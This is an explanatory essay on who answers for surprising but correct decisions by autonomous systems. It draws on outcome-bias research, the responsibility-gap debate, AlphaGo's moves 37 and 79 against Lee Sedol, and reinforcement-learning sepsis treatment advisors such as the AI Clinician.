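# Accountability for surprising but correct decisions by autonomous systems

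## What makes a machine's decision surprising, correct and hard to answer for

Autonomous systems are machines that act in the world without a person directing each step. They mostly do roughly what a competent person would have done, but occasionally one takes an action that experts would have rejected, and the action works. The best-known case is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but similar cases have come up in medicine, aviation, driving, war and finance. The practical problem is that somebody may have to explain and justify a decision that no person made and that nobody in the field would have recommended.

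In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory where one person presses a button and robots do the rest. During one production run, the robots detect a missing part. Instead of halting, they change the design and make a substitute from other components. The finished car works but differs considerably from the blueprint. Were the robots right to do this, and who should answer for it?

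### Surprising to whom, and correct by what standard

A decision is surprising here if competent people in the field would not have expected it or would not have chosen it. An engineer who knows a robot well, for example, may fully expect it to improvise but still think it should have stopped. An operator may be astonished by a decision that the robot's developers consider routine. A claim that a machine surprised people is therefore incomplete without specifying which people.

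A decision can be judged correct by at least four standards: its outcome, the system's objective, the rules in force, and the evidence available at the time. The robots were right by outcome because the car works. They met their objective if the software rewarded finished cars, but not if it rewarded cars that match the blueprint. They broke the rules if the plant forbids untested parts. The evidence supported their decision if something already on record, such as a strength test, made the substitute part a reasonable choice.

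Some fields do not offer all four. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that legal proceedings have no correct answer apart from the procedure, and that the only check on the result of one legal procedure is another. So nobody can score a program that advises judges against the true verdicts, as they could score a weather forecast against the actual weather.

The terms for the human side are also easy to confuse. Responsibility is a person's or body's moral connection to an outcome, the kind that can earn praise or blame. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or to suffer punishment for it. If the substitute part snaps on the motorway, the manufacturer may owe damages even though nobody at the plant did anything blameworthy. If it never snaps, the plant manager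 may still have to account for the substitution to a safety regulator. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) treats moral responsibility and moral accountability as interchangeable, but it also distinguishes them from liability, since either moral responsibility or liability can exist without the other.

Causing something is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not morally responsible for them.

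### Why a good result is weak evidence

Most people who hear about the factory will start from the fact that the car works. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested how far such facts distort judgment. They use "outcome bias" to mean judging the quality of a decision partly by its result when the result has no bearing on that quality.

In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died. The physician had the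 same information in both versions, and by a simple calculation the operation offered 13.8 expected years of life (0.92 × 15), against 10 without it.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but they had still shown outcome bias in their own judgments.

Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was if anything larger, with the decision rated 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The decision also looked less unusual after a success, when people were more inclined to think that most others would have chosen the operation too (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The difference is modest, but experts who have already seen a strange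 decision succeed are poor judges of how strange it was, so their opinion is most useful if recorded before the outcome is known.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to trust a machine. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card was a reason to leave the unknown deck, while the winning classmate left it despite having drawn a red card.

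Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey allow that a result can fairly count when the decider may have known something that the judge does not. They also allow it when the result belongs to a run of similar decisions, because a player can learn what is in an unknown deck by drawing from it repeatedly. Both points apply to machines with some force, since a trained system may respond to patterns in its data that no expert has noticed. But a single result is very weak evidence. Suppose a system's surprising choices succeed either 60% or 50% of the time, and an observer thinks the two rates equally likely. One success raises the observer's confidence in the 60% rate from 50% to about 55%.

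### Counting the disagreements

The observer needs a long record of only the surprising decisions. A general accuracy figure is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000 cases, and experts independently say what they would have done in each.

| | Cases | System right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System agrees with experts | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| System disagrees with experts | 100 | 60 | 60% |
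| All cases | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy, but for someone facing a recommendation that the experts reject, the relevant figure is 60%. The cases where the system and the experts agreed cannot show that the system is better, because both gave the same answer. If every case has just two options, the experts were right in the 40 disagreements that the system got wrong, so they were right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. The system's advantage, 94% against 92%, comes entirely from the tenth of cases where they disagreed.

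Even the 60% is shaky, since with only 100 disagreements the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. There is a further difficulty, which Baron and Hershey mention in passing: in medicine the result of the option not taken usually stays unknown. The natural comparison is then between two groups of disagreements, one in which people followed the system and one in which they followed the experts. Suppose that the true success rates are 60% and 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

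n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. Two groups make 770 disagreements. At one disagreement in every ten cases, it takes 7,700 cases to collect them. A large hospital network might manage that. Anyone judging one startling decision has a sample of one.

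### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even if the numbers favoured the system, it would still be unclear who answers for a particular decision. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody does for some machines.

He starts with ordinary machines. The operator answers for what a machine does while it works as its manual describes, because she can learn from the manual what to expect, which puts her in control. When it doesn't work that way, the manufacturer answers for it. This practice rests on the principle that others may fairly hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that she could freely choose among alternatives.

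Matthias claims that nobody involved with a learning machine meets either condition. Its makers lack knowledge because a neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so they can only test it and watch what it does. They lack control because a machine that learns on the job keeps changing after it leaves their hands. His strongest example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions lead to the most reward, and so has to be free to make errors. He imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, missing an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this. A responsibility gap exists where a machine causes an outcome and no person had enough control or knowledge to bear the responsibility fairly.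 In Matthias's view, good statistics do not close this gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance neither rules out errors nor identifies who is responsible for one.

The point about control is somewhat weaker when training ends before release, because the makers can then test the same version that people will rely on. This doesn't weaken the point about knowledge, because a fixed network can be just as hard to interpret as one that keeps learning.

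The most natural reply is that somebody switched the machine on. Calderonio built the factory example around this idea, since there would be no car without a person to press the button. Lauwaert and Oimann defend a version of it with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the crash but had knowingly taken the risk. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, extends responsibility to harms that nobody foresaw. She traces it to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, from the user on the spot to the people who designed and approved the system. She treats blame as a separate matter that depends on whether they were negligent and whether the purpose justified the risk.

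How well this works for surprising decisions depends on how specifically one describes what people foresaw. The driver could foresee a seizure and a crash, and both happened. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable, and Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the robots' improvisation. The plant's owners could foresee that adaptive robots would sometimes depart from the blueprint, but not that they would choose this substitute. It seems fair to make the owners answer for running a plant whose robots improvise, but it is much harder to say that this particular part was their doing.

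Another approach is to settle who must answer before anything happens. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did everything right. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the family an account. Many of the people who build, test, approve and use an AI system have duties of this sort, so Kiener finds too many answerable people where Matthias found none. The law can also assign responsibility by convention. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They suggest similar treatment for AI agents that have no traceable owner. Such arrangements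 secure an explanation or a payment but do not show that anyone deserved blame, which is roughly Calderonio's complaint about legal solutions in general.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), thinks the concept is defective and would split it into two, one for gaps in knowledge and another for misaligned control. Lauwaert and Oimann add that a gap, if there is one, might matter less than Matthias feared, because engineers can often repair a system and prevent the problem from recurring even when there is nobody to punish.

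### When the outcome is good

Nearly all of these arguments are about harm, but Matthias lists praise and gratitude beside blame when he explains responsibility, and his two conditions apply to good and bad results alike. If nobody at the factory had enough control or knowledge to be blamed for a substitute that snaps, nobody can take credit for one that holds. The same would apply to what the philosopher Thomas Simpson calls unpredictable brilliance, a machine's capacity to make effective choices that experts would not have made or recognised.

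The replies to Matthias apply less well when the outcome is good. Kiener's condition applies only where there is a harm to answer for. Knowingly taking a risk can make a person responsible for the injury that follows, but it is less clear that it earns them praise for a benefit nobody had in mind. The owners can claim credit for building a plant that adapts, and for testing it well if they did, but not for the ingenuity of the particular part.

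People's ordinary judgments seem more generous. Aiyer and colleagues expected people to assign more responsibility for the failed operation than for the successful one, but people assigned more for the successful one (6.01 versus 5.51 on a seven-point scale). The study used a single medical story with human deciders, so it is weak evidence about machines, but it doesn't support the idea that people are quicker to blame than to credit.

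Accountability is a separate matter because it attaches to the decision, which carried the same risk whatever the outcome. The bypass operation had an 8% chance of killing the patient whether or not he survived. A plant that fits an untested part puts its customers at risk whether or not the part holds. That is a reason to demand the same account of a surprising success as of a surprising failure. But a success leaves no injured party to demand one, and, as Baron and Hershey observe, commissions of inquiry do not usually look into policy decisions that turned out well. If the substitute part was a lucky guess, the plant may not find out until a later one breaks.

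## AlphaGo's move 37 and how it has been explained

A surprising decision is easier to assess in Go than in a car factory, because every game has a winner and later programs can analyse each move. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo played Black in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before.

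Towards the end of the first hour, Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, put a black stone in a mostly open area on the right of the board. It stood diagonally next to one of Lee's stones, on the side facing the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to stop the opponent from growing towards the middle. Shoulder hits were familiar, but not this far from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's was on the fifth, which lets the opponent collect territory along the fourth line. Professionals of the time considered that too much to give away.

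Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank (9-dan), was giving the English commentary. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming somebody had entered the move wrongly. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he said. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply.

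Lee resigned at move 211 and said he had never felt ahead. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program's estimate had favoured it from the midway point, while the professional commentators still could not tell who was leading.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label it version 13 and the program that played Lee in Seoul version 18, so the numerical settings below may differ from those used against Lee.

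A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out the moves worth examining and another to judge positions without playing them out to the end.

The first, the policy network, takes in the board and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's next move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, its top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A move's prior is the probability this network gives it before any search.

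DeepMind then improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning. The copy played earlier versions of itself, and after each game training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Even so, the full program played better with priors from the weaker, human-trained original. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people spread their attention over several promising moves, while the improved copy concentrates on a single one.

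DeepMind used the improved copy to train the second network, the value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. DeepMind had first tried training the value network on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. So the team had the improved copy play about 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

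A tree search combines the two networks. The program runs many simulations from the current board position, each following a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet explored. The policy network supplies prior probabilities for the moves available there. The program then evaluates the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one game played to the end by a much cruder and faster policy. It includes this evaluation in the running average for every move along the line.

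At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the move so far, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). P(a) is its prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from that position. The constant c was 5 in the October version. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that a human would probably play and shrinks as the program tries them. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often. That is usually also the move with the best average, but a few outliers affect the count less than the average.

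Suppose there are only two legal moves. The favourite has a prior of 0.99 and the odd move a prior of 0.01. Every simulation of the favourite returns 0.10, every simulation of the odd move returns 0.20, and an untried move counts as 0. With c = 5, the program tries the favourite 121 times in a row. At that point the favourite scores 0.10 + 4.95 × 11 ÷ 122 ≈ 0.546 and the odd move scores 0 + 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, so the next simulation goes to the odd move. It returns 0.20, and the odd move then gradually receives a larger share of the simulations.

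| Simulations so far | Tries of the favourite | Tries of the odd move | Move played if the search stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 121 | 1 | Favourite |
| 1,000 | about 975 | about 25 | Favourite |
| 9,600 | about 4,800 | about 4,800 | Either |
| 100,000 | about 15,600 | about 84,400 | Odd move |

The odd move is better throughout, but a program with time for only 1,000 simulations would play the favourite. If the odd move had a prior of 0.0001, the program would need about 58,000 simulations before trying it once. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, wondered whether the program might never try some legal moves. Under this rule, an untried move's bonus grows with √N, so given enough time the program would try every legal move, but it may have to play before then.

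### What "one in ten thousand" measured

Nearly every account of move 37 gives its probability as one in ten thousand. After the match, Google said the move had that chance "of being played by a human". The figure is the policy network's prior, which estimates how often people would choose the move in that position. It does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move or how good the move was. DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later page on the project's history, shortens the description to a one in ten thousand chance "of being used", which omits that the estimate is about human players.

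A low prior is also less remarkable than it sounds. More than 300 points on the board were still empty, and the priors of all the legal moves have to add up to 1, so most moves get very small priors. Many of those moves are blunders. Move 37 stood out because it had both a tiny prior and a high evaluation.

The network had learned to predict mainly the moves of strong amateurs. The reactions in Seoul show that the move surprised professionals too, but nobody measured how rarely a professional would have chosen it. The figure is also hard to check by counting, because a position 36 moves into a game of Go hardly ever occurs twice.

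### Four rounds of explanation

On the day of the game, people mostly explained the move by its effect on the board. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected it with two earlier black moves at the bottom, the 15th, which had also looked premature, and the 29th. In his reading, the move, a shoulder hit, made those stones effective, and AlphaGo ended up with about 10 points of territory there. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called the move "rare and intriguing" but reserved "exquisite" for Lee's answer.

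David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, watched from a control room where screens showed the program's running estimate of its chances, but he had no more insight into the move than anyone else when it appeared. Afterwards he went through the program's calculations and found the one in ten thousand figure. He said that human games had given the move a tiny prior, and that what the program had learned from playing itself outweighed it. He described this as a process of "introspection and analysis", which is misleading if it suggests that AlphaGo examined its own reasons. The program kept priors, counts and averages, which explain how the search selected the move but not what was good about the resulting positions.

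Bailey also tried to work out where the high evaluation came from. She reasoned that it must have come from the value network, because the fast policy that plays out the quick games had learned from human moves. This is plausible but not certain, since the fast policy only had to play on from the position after move 37 and could have won from there even if it was unlikely to choose that move. She also concluded that a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might well have played elsewhere. That conclusion is sounder, because both the training and the quick games involve chance.

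The third round came in September, when DeepMind published commentaries on all five games. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, reports that Fan Hui wrote them with the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, using assessments the program made during play. *Game 5*, the commentary on the last game by Fan, Gu and Zhou, gives AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning at intervals (56% after move 26, 76% after move 80, 92% by move 144) and the continuations the program preferred. When AlphaGo's 40th move surprises them, the commentators add their own explanation that the stone loosely connects the white groups on the left with those on the right. They write that once they had seen the move, they all agreed it was right.

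That reason may well be correct, and it is more useful to a player than a percentage, but it didn't come from the program. AlphaGo produced a number and a sequence of moves, and three strong players worked out an idea that would make sense of them. The general account in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) is also a human interpretation. It attributes the program's strength to its judgment of influence, meaning the effect of stones on the area around them, and not to any single move. Baker and Fan say that human players avoid exchanges that give up something definite for an uncertain gain. Move 37 fits this description well, since it gave White secure territory on the right in return for influence towards the centre.

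The fourth round needed a better player than any of these people, and KataGo, a free Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, lets anyone check an old game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

KataGo's main developer has since given a less dramatic account of the move. A recent version of the network gives move 37 a prior of about 25% before any search, and the program's evaluation of the game barely changes over that move and the next few. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. The developer also doubts that anyone can put the reason for the move into words. The continuations are not hard to work out, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. The developer thinks this judgment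 comes down to an intuition that strong programs have and that professionals in 2016 did not.

AlphaGo's 0.01% prior for the move and KataGo's 25% prior measure different things, so the gap does not show that the move has become 2,500 times less surprising. AlphaGo's policy network predicted what people would do, while KataGo's learned from the program's games against itself, so its prior predicts what a very strong program would choose. The move can be natural for KataGo even if hardly any amateur of 2016 would have played it.

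### Did the move win the game?

In the popular account, which military writers have also used, AlphaGo won because it found a move beyond human understanding. DeepMind's history page calls the move "pivotal" and says it helped AlphaGo win the game.

The evidence that the move was "pivotal" is poor. If KataGo's evaluation hardly changes, the game did not turn there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a post drafted in the month of the match, states that the move "did not win the game" and cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blames the defeat on Lee's mistakes in overtime, when he had only a minute for each move. The move may have helped indirectly, by unsettling Lee and using up 15 minutes of his two hours, but a sufficiently strange bad move could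 have done the same.

The claim that move 37 was "beyond human understanding" is somewhat easier to defend, at least for 2016. Professionals rejected the move on sight, and nobody has produced an explanation that would let an ordinary player find the next move of this kind. But KataGo's developer thinks it differs only in degree from the surprising moves that top professionals play against strong amateurs.

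Whether move 37 was correct depends on AlphaGo's objective, which was to win by any margin. According to one of its creators, AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. By that standard, the move was among the best available, and so were some ordinary moves. This conclusion is modest, but much better supported than "it worked", which is open to outcome bias and doesn't show how AlphaGo would have fared with a conventional move.

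KataGo's assessment is not fully independent, however, because KataGo, like AlphaGo, combines neural networks with tree search and learns from self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo by steering play into a kind of position that KataGo evaluated wrongly. The same method worked against other strong Go programs. Programs built in similar ways can share a weakness, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between systems with different faults. Nothing suggests that such a weakness affects the evaluation of move 37, since the move involves none of the sharp fighting in which these programs tend to go wrong.

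### The mistake at move 79

Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position when Lee, playing White, made a surprising move of his own. At move 78, he wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board. Gu Li said that he had not foreseen it at all. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79 and still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned at move 180.

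In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a player reports Hassabis as saying that the program had put the chance of Lee's move below one in ten thousand. This suggests that AlphaGo missed the move's consequences because priors guide its search for the opponent's moves as well as its own. A reply with a tiny prior gets few simulations, so the program can overlook what follows from it. The search had overcome a tiny prior to reach a good move in game two, but it apparently had not spent enough simulations on Lee's move in game four. David Ormerod, who covered the match for a Go website, likewise suspected a known weakness of this kind of search, which can discard a line of play that turns out to matter.

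At both move 37 and move 79, the control room could see only the program's estimate, which favoured AlphaGo. Someone who had learned from game two to trust the program when experts doubted it would also have trusted it at move 79, and would have discovered the mistake eight moves later. A steady estimate also does not show whether a move was good. In game five, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die. Fan and colleagues call the choice foolish from a human point of view, but they note that the estimate had barely moved and suggest that AlphaGo got compensation elsewhere. Hassabis said that the program had made a "bad mistake" early in that game, which AlphaGo went on to win.

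The type of position is a better guide to whether a move can be trusted than the program's confidence. According to KataGo's developer, Go programs far surpass people at judging quiet positions with many reasonable moves, but they are weakest in sharp fights where one exact sequence decides everything, and professionals still sometimes out-calculate them there. Move 37 belongs to the first type and move 79 to the second. It would therefore be sensible to keep separate records for the two types, just as a hospital should count only the cases where a system and its doctors disagree.

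### Teaching people what the program has learned

If the reason for a move cannot be put into words, people may still be able to learn it from examples. Professionals have done so informally since 2016. AlphaGo often invaded a corner early in the game, which textbooks discouraged, and Baker and Fan report that at least one professional soon tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, used another of the program's corner sequences in a tournament game and won. But one win is weak evidence that the sequence is good, and a player can copy an opening without understanding it.

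*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this more carefully in chess. The researchers used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing itself. For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with an inferior line its search had considered, and looked for a direction that consistently distinguished the two.

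Most directions found in this way are useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another machine. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

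Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kinds, and finally they solved new puzzles built from the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first. The researchers gave them moves and lines of play but did not describe the concepts in words.

Four people is a tiny sample. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so familiarity with the style of puzzle may account for some of the gain. And the first filter favours concepts that are easy to pass on, so the result is a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Still, it is better evidence of understanding than a commentary on move 37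 written after the event, because the grandmasters had to find good moves in positions whose answers they had not seen.

### Who deserves the credit?

The Korean Go association awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank for its "sincere efforts". Lee said move 37 had convinced him that the program was creative. But Google called AlphaGo "really a human achievement", though nobody proposed crediting Huang, who placed the stone on the board for the program.

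*Can AlphaGo be apt subjects for Praise/Blame for "Move 37"?* (2023) argues that the programmers cannot take praise for the move, because they neither intended nor imagined it, and that most people hesitate to praise an algorithm. Nobody would then deserve praise for an excellent move. The paper finds this so counterintuitive that it concludes someone or something must deserve praise. This last step is weak, because people admire plenty of things, such as a sunset or a lucky bounce, without thinking that anyone earned the admiration. The result may seem counterintuitive only because we are used to good Go moves being made by a player.

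It is better to separate credit for the move from credit for the system. One of AlphaGo's creators said, "we have no idea what moves it will come up with", so under Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control, no one on the team can claim personal credit for move 37. The team can still receive credit for a design in which evidence from self-play could override human habit, which the selection rule shows was a deliberate choice. The DeepMind team is more closely connected to the move than the factory's owners were to the substitute part, because the team built the program to find moves that its human examples would not have suggested. The amateurs whose games trained the policy network also contributed, though hardly anyone mentions them.

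Outside games, questions of credit also involve blame. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who produce something with a language model earn less credit for a good result than blame for a bad one. On this view, credit depends on a person's skill and effort, and the machine reduces both. But people can be blamed for carelessness alone, such as passing on a false claim without checking it, and using a machine does not excuse that.

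*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text when the model was personalised on the user's own earlier writing than when it was a standard model. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. This fits the argument fairly well, since credit rose with the person's contribution and blame mostly did not. However, the study was about people using an AI tool, whereas DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo.

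AI systems now also find mathematical proofs, and somebody has to decide whose names go on the paper. Many journals refuse to list an AI system as an author.

A proof-checking program can verify every step of a proof, so a proof's correctness, unlike the merits of move 37, need not be in doubt. Verification does not settle who deserves the credit, partly because readers have always used an author's name on a paper to learn both who had the idea and whom to ask when something is unclear or wrong. A model may have produced the idea, but it cannot answer for the paper, so the people who publish the proof must, even if none of them could have found it.

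## Sepsis treatment advice that departs from what doctors do

Researchers have built several programs that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, and the programs' advice differs from what doctors usually do. A Go player can check a doubtful move by setting up the position again and playing on from it with a stronger program, but an unusual treatment is much harder to judge because a doctor cannot return the patient to the same condition and try again.

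Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection, and it affects nearly 50 million people a year. Blood pressure often falls so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs, while high doses of vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm or cut off the blood supply to fingers and toes. When fluids alone cannot maintain the blood pressure, the patient may be in septic shock, for which Habli and colleagues give a hospital mortality of over 40%.

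Doctors traditionally gave fluid until it brought no further improvement, then started a vasopressor, aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Many specialists now doubt that one target suits every patient, and they disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. So a recommendation that surprises one intensive-care doctor may be what a colleague would have prescribed.

### How the AI Clinician learned from records

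*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The AI Clinician is a decision-support system, so a doctor would accept, change or reject its advice. The study used only past records, so no doctor acted on the recommendations.

The AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors had already done, because researchers could not let it learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo did in games against itself, on real patients. The records covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital, and the researchers used 80% of them for training.

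The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each step included 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states, according to how similar the patients' data were. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five bands each, the lowest being zero, which gave 25 possible actions.

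For every state and action, the program estimated from the records how likely a patient was to be in each of the other states four hours later. Survival to 90 days earned a reward of 100 points, and death a penalty of 100. With these figures it could work backwards from the outcome. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the value of action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. Suppose one dose leads to a state worth 80 points in 90% of cases and to a state worth −20 in the rest. It is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 = 70 points, and the program prefers it to a dose that always leads to a state worth 60.

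The researchers built 500 such models and chose one by its estimated performance on the remaining records. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On average, the model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. These patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed its recommendations. Doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time. When they differed, the doctors' dose was lower in three cases out of four.

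These recommendations were less unusual than move 37. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues later replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), explaining that they limited the program to actions doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The advice in those states would presumably have surprised most doctors, although a few had done the same thing.

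The researchers also tried to explain the recommendations by training a second model to predict when the program would give each drug. The variables that mattered most to the predictions were medically sensible, but Komorowski and colleagues concede that this analysis does not explain the advice for an individual patient. A doctor who wants to know why a particular patient should have more vasopressor learns only which measurements tend to matter across thousands of patients.

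The program also could not take everything relevant into account. Habli and colleagues point out that some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. It also considers only the patient's present state, so it might recommend sudden changes in a vasopressor dose that doctors would normally adjust gradually. A doctor at the bedside cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it results from missing information or from a pattern no doctor has noticed.

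### Scoring advice that nobody followed

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of sepsis treatments on individual outcomes as "largely unknowable". If a patient receives extra fluid and dies, nobody can tell whether a vasopressor would have saved her, and if she survives, she might have survived with the vasopressor too. No simulator models septic patients well enough to show what the other treatment would have done.

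Researchers therefore estimate how a policy would have performed across many patients, a policy being a rule that assigns a treatment to each state. The usual method is off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy from records produced under another. The AI Clinician study used a version called weighted importance sampling. Each patient's record receives a weight

w = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy gives this dose ÷ probability that doctors give it)

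and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Suppose that doctors chose a certain dose for one patient in five, and the new policy would always choose it. Each patient who received that dose then counts five times, to stand in for the four similar patients who did not.

By this method, the AI Clinician's policy scored 84.5 points on the test hospitals and the doctors' actual treatment scored 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

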